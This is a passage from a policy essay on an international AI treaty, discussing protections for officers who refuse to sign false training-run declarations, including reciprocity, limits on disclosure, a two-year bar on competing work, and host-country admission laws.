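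Reciprocity is necessary but less persuasive. Every member would make the same promise to every other member's officers, so nobody could call the rule one-sided, though its effects might be. An American officer can usually leave without help, while a Chinese officer may not be able to, so China would give up more control. China could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a promise that American officers who disclose violations won't be prosecuted under secrecy laws.

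Limits on what officers disclose would also help. Inspectors need to know where and when a training run took place and how large it was, but they don't need the model's code or the methods that made it work. The treaty could restrict interviews to a published list of questions and forbid the host's intelligence services from asking others. Nobody could enforce this perfectly, because an officer might live in the host country for 40 years and could reveal secrets in private conversation. The restriction is more believable when the host has no leading AI company to pass the secrets to.

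A bar on competing work deals more directly with poaching. In the earlier example, a training specialist's knowledge lost three-quarters of its value after two years away from the field. The officer would need full pay during that time. How much poaching matters depends on the treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans most of what a head of training could do for a rival, so one would be useful mainly to another cheat. Under a looser treaty that let companies compete below a size limit, the same person would also be very valuable to rivals that comply.

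Together these terms would make the guarantee a poor way to recruit spies. A rival would get an officer who lived in a third country, answered only approved questions and couldn't work on competing models for two years. A government might still object to any of its citizens living abroad at foreign expense after disobeying an order. That objection is harder to meet, because the guarantee exists to make it possible to disobey an order to sign a false declaration.

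If a government accepts the rest of the treaty but not this clause, willing hosts could pass their own laws admitting officers who refuse to sign. Those officers would not have the protected family meetings or the home state's promise not to stop anyone from travelling. Such laws would work best for officers already abroad, and the home state would have a strong reason to recall its other officers from abroad.
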